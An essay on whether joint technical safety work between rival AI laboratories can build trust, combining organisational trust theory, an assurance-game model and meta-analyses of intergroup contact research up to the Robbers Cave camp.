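# Whether joint technical safety work can build trust between rival AI laboratories

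## What mistrust between AI laboratories is and how cooperation could reduce it

A few companies, called AI laboratories in the field, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The laboratories compete for customers, researchers, investors and computing power, but since 2025 some have also worked together on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have run their own safety tests on each other's models, and several laboratories have begun to warn each other about threats and coordinate some public disclosures.

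Joint safety work is directly useful because a second team may find a flaw that the developer's own team missed. It is harder to tell whether the work also makes the rivals trust each other more. Social psychologists have studied a general version of this question since the 1950s as the contact hypothesis, the claim that interaction between members of different groups reduces hostility between the groups.

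The question became pressing for AI companies in September 2026, when the heads of several laboratories said publicly that AI development needs to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all took that position within days of each other, but competition and the pursuit of profit made it hard for them to act on it together, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argued that most ways of slowing down jointly would require some trust between the laboratories, because even with outside inspectors each company would have to believe that the others were trying to honor the spirit of the agreement. Zarkesh had led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and resigned about three months earlier.

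### Trust, assurance and verification

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party risks harm because it expects the other to do something that matters to it and not to take advantage, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Since trust requires this risk, a laboratory that holds friendly meetings with a rival but gives it nothing of value has not trusted it.

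Trust is not the same as cooperation, although the two are easy to confuse because outsiders can usually see only the cooperation. Mayer and colleagues describe several circumstances in which people cooperate without trust: a third party will punish anyone who cheats, nothing important is at risk, or the other side's own interests already push it towards the right behaviour. Trust also requires more than predictability. Their example is a manager who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Subordinates can predict this, so they keep bad news to themselves.

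*Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan*, a 1994 paper by Toshio and Midori Yamagishi, defines assurance as the perception that incentives will lead a partner to cooperate, so that there is no need to rely on the partner's character. One laboratory has assurance, for example, if it is confident that another will keep its test results secret because a contract provides for damages or because the other has handed over equally sensitive results of its own. Such assurance is valuable, but it gives little indication of what the other laboratory would do after the contract lapsed.

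Verification means checking directly what the other party has done, so that less depends on trust. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, close to that of an employee, to check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step regardless of what the others did. ABC News reported that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. If the arrangement works, Anthropic's managers could find out whether OpenAI ran a particular safety test without having to trust Altman. They would still have to trust the evaluators, and somebody would still have to settle the ambiguous cases that Zarkesh expects.

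American antitrust law makes it difficult for rival laboratories to replace trust with contracts, at least on the pace of development. Amodei concedes in his essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally awkward and would need government support. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the main American antitrust statute, alleging an agreement to slow AI down, and had based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Although a complaint is not a ruling, this one probably gives company lawyers a reason to keep any understanding about pace informal, and informal understandings depend most on trust.

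One laboratory can judge whether another is trustworthy by its ability, benevolence and integrity, the three factors that Mayer and colleagues identify. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the trusting party for reasons other than profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, so a company that consistently pursued profit at any cost would not normally have it.

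Rivals can trust each other's ability without trusting each other's integrity or benevolence. The leading laboratories have little reason to doubt each other's ability to build models, and if a rival might misuse what it learns, greater ability makes it more dangerous. A joint technical project produces a good deal of evidence about ability and some about integrity, since each side can see whether the other keeps to the terms. It seems to produce rather little about benevolence, because a company may join for its own benefit and behave impeccably throughout. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship and benevolence to matter more later, as the parties learn more about each other.

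They also stress that trust is specific to a domain. Someone may trust a colleague with a technical analysis but not with an important customer. Similarly, a laboratory might rely on a rival's testers to report a weakness privately but believe nothing the rival's management says about its next model.

### Engineers, safety teams and chief executives

People inside a company may hold different views of the same competitor, so saying that one company trusts another is shorthand. Mayer and colleagues built their model for one individual's trust in another and warned that research goes wrong when it shifts between levels of analysis. Wiglaf Journal's *Trust and Business Relationships* summarises work by Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone, who found that in dealings between firms, such as vendors and their customers, trust between people is distinct from trust between organisations.

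Staff at different levels of an AI laboratory differ mainly in what they can put at risk. Engineers who set up a joint test need to believe that their counterparts are competent and will handle access and data as agreed. Safety researchers expose more, such as unfinished methods, embarrassing results and frank opinions about their own company's models. Chief executives decide when to train and release models and whether to hold back when a competitor might not, and a mistake could lose the company its position. Good relations among safety researchers may influence a chief executive, through advice or by making a rival's claims easier to check, but they may also have no effect on the most important decisions.

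The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic mistrust each other despite having worked together for years. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and helped to drive the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of its early language models, before leaving in December 2020 with six colleagues who founded Anthropic with him. 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* summarises an account of the split that the journalist Kevin Roose published in The Atlantic in September 2026 after more than 150 interviews. By that account, Amodei had begun to record occasions when he believed Altman had misled him. During the private testing of GPT-3, for instance, Amodei asked for the list of approved customers, received one, and later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. His complaint was about Altman's integrity. People who know both men told Roose that the two still hold each other in contempt.

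量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese-language summary of Roose's article, recalls the AI summit in India in February 2026, where Prime Minister Narendra Modi invited the industry's leaders on stage to join hands for a photograph. Altman and Amodei did not take each other's hand and ended up touching elbows. The accounts of the quarrel rest partly on unnamed sources, and both sides have an interest in how the story comes out, so the details deserve some caution. The outline is awkward, though, for anyone who expects joint technical work to build trust by itself. These two men had years of it. (They were also fighting over the direction of a single company, which separate firms running a joint test are not.)

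### What the laboratories suspect of each other

One fear is that a rival will copy a laboratory's model through distillation, which means training another, usually weaker, model on its outputs. Zarkesh counts distillation among the ways Anthropic has sped up AI development in China. A laboratory that opens a model to a competitor's testers for joint testing also supplies outputs on which the competitor could train.

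Poaching is an older worry. When Amodei's group left OpenAI in 2020, the two sides argued over the terms of the separation. According to 量子位, they disagreed about how many employees the group could take, how long each side would refrain from recruiting the other's staff, whether the group could take internal research material, and whether the two sides could criticise each other in public. These subjects are a fair list of what such companies fear from each other.

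Public criticism matters because safety is also a selling point. *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* (Hagey, Wall Street Journal, March 2026) reported that Amodei had privately likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product, and that Anthropic staff understood the company's brand strategy was to present itself as the "healthy alternative". Amodei may well believe this, but a competitor who has read it has reason to wonder what Anthropic will do with the weaknesses its testers find in the competitor's models, and whether it will use a joint report as advertising.

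Laboratories also fear that a rival will race ahead. In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told staff to speed up a competing product, according to four people cited in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. The same reaction would be more damaging under an agreed slowdown, because a rumour that one party was cheating could be enough to make the others cheat too. The choice of rules also creates suspicion. Zarkesh points out that any method of limiting the pace would suit some laboratories better than others, which makes it hard to tell an honest objection from a self-interested one.

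Some of this suspicion may be convenient for the people who hold it. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic justifies building frontier models largely by saying it does not trust others to lead, so a kinder view of OpenAI would weaken the case for Anthropic's own acceleration. If that is right, people at Anthropic will be reluctant to credit a rival's good behaviour. Zarkesh's opinion of the competitors softened after hundreds of conversations with their employees, with safety specialists and with journalists. This may be weak evidence for the contact hypothesis, though Zarkesh had already resigned with doubts and no longer held a job that the pessimistic view helped to justify.

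### The employee statement of July 2026

Staff views on risk, at least, look less hostile than relations between the two chief executives. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Every company and country, they wrote, was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

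Laboratory leaders signed as well as safety researchers. The first twenty names include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and several founders of Anthropic. Amodei is the only laboratory chief executive among the twenty. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a race in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to create common knowledge, and wanted the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved.

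The statement helps by creating common knowledge. An engineer at Google who privately worries about the pace of AI development now knows that hundreds of counterparts elsewhere share the worry, and that they know it is shared. But people can agree about a danger and still expect each other to cheat. The signatories did not say whether they would believe a rival that promised to slow down, and they addressed their request to a government, which can provide assurance and verification where trust is missing. The statement is therefore good evidence of shared concern under competitive pressure but weak evidence of trust. Researchers could survey laboratory staff on how far they would rely on each competitor, and for what, but no such survey has turned up so far.

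### How a joint project could change beliefs

Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to share a sensitive safety finding or withhold it. If both share, each gets a payoff of 4. If both withhold, each gets 2. If only one shares, it gets 0, and the laboratory that withholds gets 3 because it learns something and gives nothing away. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and rough spacing matter. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Both laboratories do best when both share, so each has reason to withhold only if it fears that the other might.

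Let *p* be the probability that the partner shares. Sharing then yields 4*p* on average, and withholding yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Sharing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above two-thirds. At even odds, even a well-meaning laboratory withholds, because withholding yields 2.5 on average and sharing yields 2.

Now suppose that some laboratories are exploitative. An exploitative laboratory gets 5 rather than 3 by taking a partner's finding and giving nothing back, so it does better by withholding whether or not the partner shares. Assume for now that a trustworthy partner always shares and an exploitative one never does. The probability that a partner shares is then the probability that it is trustworthy. Suppose a laboratory initially puts this probability at 50%, and the two laboratories carry out a smaller joint task before deciding whether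 to share the sensitive finding. A trustworthy partner completes the task 90% of the time. How much completion changes the 50% estimate depends on how often an exploitative partner would also complete the task.

If the task demands little, an exploitative partner might complete it 60% of the time, for the publicity or to get at something better later. By Bayes' rule, the belief after completion is 0.5 × 0.9 divided by (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6), or 60%, which is up from 50% but still short of two-thirds. If the task would set back an exploitative partner, so that it completes the task only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives about 82%, and sharing becomes worthwhile. If a regulator compels both types to do the task and both comply equally often, the belief stays at 50%.

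| Joint task | Trustworthy partner completes it | Exploitative partner completes it | Belief after completion | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Costly | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Compelled | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows that a failed project lowers trust more than a successful one raises it. The demanding project is the most informative if it succeeds, but also the most damaging if it fails. Two successes on easy projects would raise the belief to 69%, just over the threshold, but only if each provided independent evidence. They may not, because a partner that has decided to behave well on small matters until a large one comes along will complete every easy project it gets.

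The partner is making the same calculation, so even a trustworthy laboratory may withhold if it fears exploitation. If a trustworthy partner would withhold one time in five, a laboratory that is 82% confident its partner is trustworthy can put the probability of sharing at only about 65%, which is again too low. Each side must be trustworthy and must also believe that the other considers it trustworthy.

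The political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out this logic of costly signals for states that mistrust each other. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation, and it discusses Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War as an example. In the model, the stakes of the early move must be low enough that trustworthy players dare to cooperate, but high enough that exploitative players do not cooperate in order to set up a bigger betrayal. The model always contains a range of stakes that meets both conditions, however low trust is at the start.

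Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model and found that people cooperated much less than it predicts. The 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, played two rounds in random pairs for small sums. Each player knew whether their own payoffs were benign or hostile, but knew only the chance (one-third, one-half or two-thirds) that their partner was benign. Stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth to twice those in the second. Some results fit the model. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, and players' trust rose more after a cooperative signal at higher stakes. Benign pairs also cooperated most in the second round when the first had been neither trivial nor very risky. But where initial trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate between 60% and 80% of the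 time even at middling stakes. Students playing for small sums may behave differently from chief executives, who also aren't told the odds that a rival is benign. The result still counts against the idea that deeply suspicious rivals can build trust just by choosing a gesture of the right size.

Putting numbers on a real case is hard. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its successive base models predict text, which laboratories normally guard closely. Zarkesh called this a "true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would reciprocate. As in the example, how far this should shift a rival's belief depends on how likely an exploitative company would have been to publish the same figures. Zarkesh also acknowledges that OpenAI may think a slowdown based on this measure would favour its competitive position. If so, publishing was less of a sacrifice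 than it looked, and a sceptical rival's belief should end up nearer to 60% than to 82%.

The same questions therefore apply to any case of rivals working together on safety. Who took part, and did they include anyone who decides what the company builds and releases? What did each side expose that the other could have used against it, and was each side free to refuse? Did anyone measure trust before and after, or did observers infer it because the work got done? If trust grew, did it outlast the project and spread to people who had never met their counterparts?

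## What meta-analyses of contact between groups found

The contact hypothesis grew out of research on desegregation in the United States. Pettigrew and Tropp, in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (2006), describe an early study in which Deutsch and Collins interviewed white housewives in public housing projects. Two projects in Newark put black and white residents in separate buildings, and two in New York assigned apartments without regard to race. The white women in the New York projects had better contact with their black neighbours and thought more highly of them. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport drew on such findings to argue, in *The Nature of Prejudice*, that contact reduces prejudice under the right conditions.

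Allport expected good results from only some kinds of contact. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, quote his warning that if contact stays casual, "the more contact the more trouble". Later researchers condensed his argument into four conditions.

Equal status means that neither group outranks the other during the contact, whatever their standing outside it. Two laboratories that test each other's models on the same terms would meet this condition, but a small laboratory that submits its model to a large one for inspection probably would not. Common goals are results that both groups want, such as finding out whether a model deceives its users. Cooperation means that the groups work together towards the goal. Two safety teams could want the same finding but race to publish it first instead of cooperating. Support from authorities means that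 the law, custom or the people in charge approve of the contact. In a company, the authorities are chiefly senior managers.

All four conditions concern the situation in which people meet, so safety teams from two AI laboratories could satisfy them all during a joint test while their employers kept competing for the same customers.

### The average effect of contact

Pettigrew and Tropp gathered every study they could find, up to the end of 2000, in which members of distinct groups met face to face and researchers measured the prejudice of individuals. The 515 studies had about 250,000 participants in 38 countries. Roughly half of the studies concerned race or ethnicity, and the rest concerned groups such as elderly people, gay men and lesbians, and people with physical disabilities or mental illness.

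The average correlation between contact and prejudice was about −0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that people with more contact tended to show less prejudice. The relationship was negative in 94% of the samples.

Statisticians use the formula *d* = 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) to convert a correlation *r* into a difference between two equally large groups, here one with contact and one without. Ignoring the sign, an *r* of 0.21 gives 0.42/0.978, or about 0.43 standard deviations. If prejudice scores follow a bell curve, the average person with contact is then less prejudiced than about two-thirds of the people without it. Squaring *r* gives 0.04, so contact accounts statistically for about 4% of the variation in prejudice between people. Both figures describe the same result, though the second makes it seem much smaller. Contact has a noticeable average effect but is a poor guide to how prejudiced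 any particular person will be.

Most of these studies could not show that contact caused the difference, because tolerant people may seek out more contact. Surveys and field studies made up 71% of the collection and true experiments only 5%. The experiments, which rule out that explanation by assigning people to contact at random, had a larger average correlation of −0.336, or about 0.71 standard deviations. But only nine of the 36 experimental samples concerned race or ethnicity, and those averaged −0.22, while the other 27 averaged −0.38. Contact seems to reduce some kinds of prejudice more than others, and nobody knows how much it would reduce mistrust between two companies.

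The result for workplaces is closer to the average, with a correlation of −0.224 across 73 samples from work and other organisations. Adults changed somewhat less than university students, which matters because laboratory staff are adults with settled careers.

### How contact might change attitudes

Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, tested the three most studied explanations. People may learn facts about the other group that replace their stereotypes. They may become less anxious about dealing with the group because the first few meetings go better than they feared. Or they may begin to see things from the other group's perspective and empathise with it. According to In-Mind's *Intergroup Contact Theory*, the results favour the emotional explanations, and contact is most likely to succeed when it increases positive emotions such as empathy and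 reduces negative ones such as anxiety.

All three routes could operate between laboratories, but they would not all justify more trust. A safety researcher who is less nervous about calling a counterpart at a rival company will probably pass on a warning sooner, which is useful. Empathy might help the researcher understand why the rival released a model early. Neither change makes the rival less likely to exploit a secret. Knowledge about the rival gives more direct evidence of whether it would do so, but can lower trust as well as raise it. An engineer who learns during a joint test that the other company handles confidential data carelessly should trust it less.

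### How much of the effect survives stricter tests

Published research tends to overstate average effects, because journals prefer striking results and researchers may not bother to write up dull ones. Small studies are the most vulnerable because their results vary widely by chance, so the published ones have often overestimated the effect. Pettigrew and Tropp ran six checks for this bias, and five were reassuring. The sixth, which corrected for missing small studies with small effects, reduced the overall relationship to almost nothing. Even on that test, a weaker effect remained among the 118 samples with the best comparison groups.

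Paluck, Green and Green applied a stricter standard of evidence, accepting only studies that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began. Only 27 of the hundreds of studies they reviewed qualified. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, nearly the same as in the older collection, and 24 of 27 comparisons favoured contact. But larger studies found smaller effects. Extrapolating to a study of unlimited size, they predicted an effect of about zero, with a margin of error wide enough to include substantial benefit or substantial harm. Three of the studies had published a plan of analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Their average effect was 0.016, against 0.451 for the others. That gap is large, but three studies are too few to settle the matter.

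Contact research shares this weakness with the wider field of prejudice reduction. In 2021 Paluck and colleagues reviewed 418 experiments on reducing prejudice by any method. According to Lowe's *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025), they found that most experiments had tested only brief, light interventions, that smaller experiments reported stronger effects, and that even the largest and most realistic ones often achieved little. Their review covers much besides contact, so it is indirect evidence here.

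Lowe, an economist, tried to remove the bias by starting from public registries, where researchers post the outcomes they intend to measure before they run an experiment. He then sought the results, whether or not anyone had published them. Out of 2,483 registrations, he identified 53 eligible experiments and obtained results for 41, with 39,623 participants. Contact alone improved attitudes and behaviour by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, which would raise the share of people who give a friendly answer from 50% to 54%. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, improved them by 0.13 standard deviations.

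Clochard (2026), in *Reducing Prejudice*, reached a more favourable estimate, an average of 0.29 standard deviations across 61 randomised experiments on in-person contact, whether registered or not. Two methods of correcting for selective reporting reduced the average to 0.24 and 0.17, and the registered experiments alone averaged 0.15. Part of the remaining gap between Clochard and Lowe comes from their choice of outcomes, because Lowe counted only those that researchers had named in advance as their main ones. For 13 experiments in both Lowe's review and an earlier version of Clochard's, Lowe calculated an average of 0.04 and Clochard 0.12.

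| Meta-analysis | Studies it includes | Number | Average effect (standard deviations) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | Face-to-face contact, any design, up to 2000 | 515 | 0.43 | Few randomised studies |
| Paluck, Green and Green | Random assignment, outcome at least a day after contact began | 27 | 0.39 | Larger studies found much less |
| Lowe | Registered in advance, main outcomes only, online contact included | 41 | 0.08 for contact alone, 0.13 for combined programmes | Half the programmes gave an hour of contact or less |
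| Clochard | Random assignment, in person, registered or not | 61 | 0.29, or 0.15 if registered | Signs of selective reporting |

The most credible estimate of contact's average effect is probably between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations. Lowe's figure is the least vulnerable to bias, but it may still be too high, because he could not find results for 12 eligible experiments and researchers may have been slower to write up disappointing results. Short contact does not explain his low estimate, since the effect was slightly smaller in longer programmes alone.

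The effects also vary widely around the average. Lowe estimates that about three-quarters of future programmes would have a positive effect and about a quarter a negative one. Clochard tried to predict which experiments would work best from their setting, length, participants and other features, but these explained less than 30% of the differences in results. This literature would give a laboratory little practical guidance on designing a joint project to build the most goodwill.

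### Whether Allport's conditions matter

Pettigrew and Tropp found that contact reduced prejudice even without Allport's conditions, but reduced it more with them. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.287 (about 0.60 standard deviations) in 134 samples from programmes designed around the conditions, and −0.204 (about 0.42) in the rest. The difference remained after they controlled for research quality.

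Pettigrew and Tropp could not say which condition was responsible. Within the designed programmes, samples with common goals, cooperation or equal status did no better than samples without them. Programmes that had only the support of authorities did as well as programmes that had two or more conditions. Pettigrew and Tropp still warn against concluding that support from authorities, such as a chief executive's approval, is enough on its own. They think the conditions work as a package, and that authorities' support for contact between competing or unequal groups can increase hostility.

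Support for the four conditions is weaker in randomised studies. Paluck, Green and Green point out that none of the 27 studies they reviewed deliberately varied the conditions, so nobody could tell whether the conditions affected the results. Lowe later compared the experiments that met all four conditions with the wider set. The 14 that did so in person had slightly smaller effects than the wider set, and those of the 14 that also lasted at least four hours had an average effect of only about 0.05 standard deviations. He also notes that when researchers have varied a single condition within one experiment, its presence has tended to help. He concludes that the conditions are useful but do not guarantee a large effect.

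Clochard asked online participants to read descriptions of the experiments and rate how far each one met the conditions. Surprisingly, experiments rated higher for common goals had smaller effects, by roughly 0.07 standard deviations for every ten points on a 100-point scale. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this correlation does not show that shared goals do harm. The ratings also ranged only from 43 to 86, and hardly any of the experiments brought together people who wanted opposite things. Comparing moderately shared goals with strongly shared ones may not reveal much about rivals.

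The four conditions are therefore a reasonable checklist for joint safety work, because a project that violates them takes an unnecessary risk. But they predict results poorly, and a project that satisfies them all may still change very little.

### Chosen contact and bad experiences

AI laboratories usually choose whether to work together, and can stop when they like. Pettigrew and Tropp compared samples by how much choice people had about the contact. The average correlation between contact and prejudice was −0.280 where people had no choice, −0.190 where they had some and −0.218 where they had full choice. They made this comparison mainly to check for self-selection. If the overall result merely reflected tolerant people seeking out contact, the effect should have been strongest where people could choose, but it was strongest where they had no choice.

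Pettigrew and Tropp's results suggest that people need not volunteer for contact to benefit from it, though not that forcing people together works better. The studies without choice found larger effects, but they were also better studies in general, and the link between choice and the size of the effect disappeared once Pettigrew and Tropp allowed for this.

That claim is consistent with the earlier example, in which a compelled joint task taught neither laboratory anything about the other, because the regulator in that example dictated the laboratories' conduct. A university that assigns two students to the same room forces them to meet but doesn't dictate how they treat each other, so each can still learn from the other's conduct. A rule requiring laboratories to hold regular technical meetings would resemble the room assignment, while a rule specifying exactly what they must disclose would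 resemble the earlier example.

Being able to opt out of contact matters more when the contact goes badly. Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues (2024) found in a meta-analysis, *Negativity bias in intergroup contact*, that bad contact damages attitudes more than good contact improves them. The imbalance was especially large when people could opt out and wanted to avoid the other group, and when they did not know their contacts well. A Medical Xpress (2024) summary reports that the harm was less pronounced when people had fewer chances to opt out or were motivated to take part. One plausible reason is that people who can leave after an unpleasant meeting miss later, better ones that might have corrected their first impression.

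Voluntary safety projects between laboratories are easy to leave. If one company published an embarrassing finding about its partner's model without warning, the partner could end the project and keep its low opinion of the company indefinitely. Safety researchers are often keen to take part, which should limit the damage among them, but their managers may be less keen and can cancel the project.

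Experiments rarely record such failures. Only eight of Clochard's 209 outcomes showed a significant negative effect. But researchers generally try to make the contact pleasant, and nobody in a typical experiment stands to gain commercially from embarrassing the other side.

### From the people met to the whole group

If joint work improves relations only between the engineers who do it, it will not help two companies agree on anything larger. Pettigrew and Tropp were optimistic that the benefits of contact extend beyond the people involved. In the studies they collected, contact had an average correlation of −0.231 with prejudice towards those people and −0.213 with prejudice towards their whole group, a negligible difference.

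Lowe's results are less encouraging. In experiments that measured both kinds of outcome, he found that effects on attitudes and behaviour towards the group as a whole were 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations smaller than effects on outcomes that included the people met. The average effects are so small that this gap amounts to most of them. His comparison is fairer than Pettigrew and Tropp's because it holds the contact programme constant, while they mostly compared different studies. But it rests on only six experiments for contact alone and six for combined programmes. Clochard found a positive effect for the whole group, and only a slightly larger one for the people met.

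The effect of contact may depend on how many people someone meets. In an experiment by Lowe, Chakraborty and others, Hindus worked for six days with either the same Muslim partner or a different one each day. Keeping the same partner led to closer social and economic ties. Only meeting different partners changed beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither arrangement changed behaviour towards them. If laboratories are similar, two researchers who collaborate closely for months may become friends without changing their view of each other's employers.

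Lowe also raises the possibility that people are right not to generalise, because one friendly person is a small sample. This argument is stronger for a company. A person who meets ten members of an ethnic group at random learns a little about the rest. But ten pleasant engineers at OpenAI are hardly a sample of the executives who set its release dates, so a rival could reasonably draw no conclusion about Altman from meeting them.

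### Whether findings about prejudice apply to rival companies

Prejudice is, roughly, hostility towards people because of their group, based on a faulty generalisation. Contact can reduce it by showing that the generalisation is wrong. Mistrust between AI laboratories may have a different basis. If OpenAI's managers expect Anthropic to speed up whenever it could gain a lead, they may be right about Anthropic's incentives, and then contact would have no error to correct. Using these meta-analyses to predict the effects of joint safety work therefore requires an argument that mistrust between laboratories is similar to prejudice.

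Rival laboratories can reasonably be compared, in part, to the groups in these studies. Employees of a laboratory form views about the character of people they have never met, and some of those views are probably caricatures, as Zarkesh's softened opinion of Anthropic's competitors suggests. Contact has also improved attitudes across many divisions besides race, in settings that include workplaces, and among groups whose interests conflict. Six of the seven online experiments in Lowe's review brought together supporters of opposing political parties, who compete for power. Online experiments had effects about 0.25 standard deviations larger than in-person ones. Lowe suggests that online conversation may cause less anxiety, but also that participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

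Van Assche, Swart and colleagues (2023), in *Intergroup Contact Is Reliably Associated With Reduced Prejudice*, asked whether contact still helps people who feel threatened by the other group, including by competition for money or political power. They combined 34 studies with 63,945 respondents in 19 countries, and measured trust as well as prejudice. They expected contact to do less for people who felt threatened, but the correlation between contact and better attitudes was similar in both groups, at 0.19 among people who felt highly threatened and 0.18 among those who did not.

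But these studies were correlational, and the people who had contact despite feeling threatened may already have been unusually open-minded. The researchers also measured how threatened people felt, not whether the threat was real. Someone who fears that immigrants will take local jobs may learn through contact that the immigrants next door are no danger, but a laboratory that fears a competitor will copy its methods might find that the competitor is friendly and still intends to copy them.

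The objection from accurate mistrust is serious because people can come to like someone without changing what they expect that person to do. A Democrat who has come to like a Republican still expects that person to vote Republican. Similarly, two safety researchers may like each other a great deal while each correctly predicts that the other's company will release its next model as soon as it can. Most of the research measures liking. Of Clochard's 209 outcomes, 152 came from surveys and only 21 from experimental games.

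Some of those games come closer to measuring trust as willingness to risk harm. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to send to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. Clochard estimates that his average effect would correspond to sending about one extra token out of ten. This figure is converted from the uncorrected overall average and is not a separate result for trust games. Evidence on whether real stakes weaken the effect is mixed. Lowe found that the effect of contact alone was almost 0.1 standard deviations smaller when participants' choices had real consequences than when they only answered questions. Clochard found slightly larger effects on behaviour than on survey answers.

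The evidence is also limited because every study in Pettigrew and Tropp's collection measured individuals, while laboratories are groups. The political scientist Forbes argued in 1997 that contact can cure prejudice in individuals without ending conflict between groups. Pettigrew and Tropp reply in a footnote that if better attitudes spread to the whole group, the group level is already involved. That seems a good reply for neighbourhoods, where relations between groups consist largely of how individuals treat each other, but it is weaker for companies, where a few executives decide.

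A rough calculation shows how much contact might achieve even if the findings did transfer. In the earlier example, a laboratory's estimate that its partner would share had to rise from 50% to above two-thirds. Suppose, for illustration, that estimates among a laboratory's staff have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An effect of 0.08 standard deviations would raise the average estimate by about one point, and an effect of 0.15 by about two. Even Pettigrew and Tropp's 0.43 would add only six or seven. Crossing the threshold would take an effect of about 1.1 standard deviations, far above the average in any of these reviews. Contact could still be enough for a laboratory whose estimate was already close to the threshold.

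These findings suggest that researchers in a joint project will probably become slightly less suspicious of each other as people. They are a poor guide to whether one company will rely on another when a large commercial advantage is at stake, because the contact studies barely cover that kind of reliance.

A better test would measure how accurately staff predict a rival laboratory's behaviour, as well as how warmly they feel towards it. Before and after a joint project, staff could forecast specific things the rival might do, such as whether it will publish an unflattering result on the agreed date or delay a release after a failed safety test. Researchers could then compare the forecasts with what happened. If contact made the forecasts more accurate, it would be valuable whether trust went up or down. But if staff became more confident in the rival without predicting its behaviour any better,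 their own laboratory would be easier to exploit.

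## Experiments with groups that were competing

Most of the experiments in those reviews brought together people who were not competing for anything in particular. The few experiments on groups that had been competing for a prize or living through a violent conflict are a closer comparison to rival laboratories. These experiments range from a boys' summer camp in 1954 to a football league in northern Iraq.

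### The Robbers Cave camp

In the summer of 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and several colleagues ran a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma for 22 boys, aged about eleven, who had not met before. The staff were researchers. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes how they produced hostility between two groups of boys and then reduced it. Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment* quotes the psychologist Roger Brown, who called the study "the most successful field experiment ever conducted on intergroup conflict".

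For the first week the boys lived as two separate groups, which named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers. The staff then set up a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with prizes for the winning side only. Within days the groups were trading insults, burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins. When the researchers asked the boys to name their friends in the camp, more than nine in ten of their choices were from their own group.

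Sherif first brought the groups together for activities that boys enjoy, such as meals and films. The boys used these occasions to attack each other, and in the dining hall they threw food and traded insults. Neither group had to behave well to get a meal, and a boy who threw food at the other group probably gained standing in his own.

Worchel (1973), in *The Effect of Types of Previous Interaction and Success of Combined Effort*, lists two other methods that failed in Sherif's camp studies: giving each group favourable information about the other, and giving both groups a common enemy. The second failure is discouraging for anyone who expects a shared fear of hackers or foreign competitors to unite the laboratories.

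Sherif had more success with what he called superordinate goals, which both groups badly want and neither can reach alone. They are the subject of his 1958 article *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*. For example, the staff cut off the camp's drinking water and blamed vandals. According to the website Age of the Sage, the two groups searched the pipes separately until both focused on the storage tank. Later the boys pooled their money to hire a film and pulled together on a rope to start a stalled truck.

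The boys went back to insulting each other after working together to get the water running again, but relations improved over several joint tasks. By the end of the camp, most friendship choices still went to the boys' own group, but the Rattlers gave 36% of theirs to Eagles, up from 6%, and the Eagles gave 23% of theirs to Rattlers, up from about 8%.

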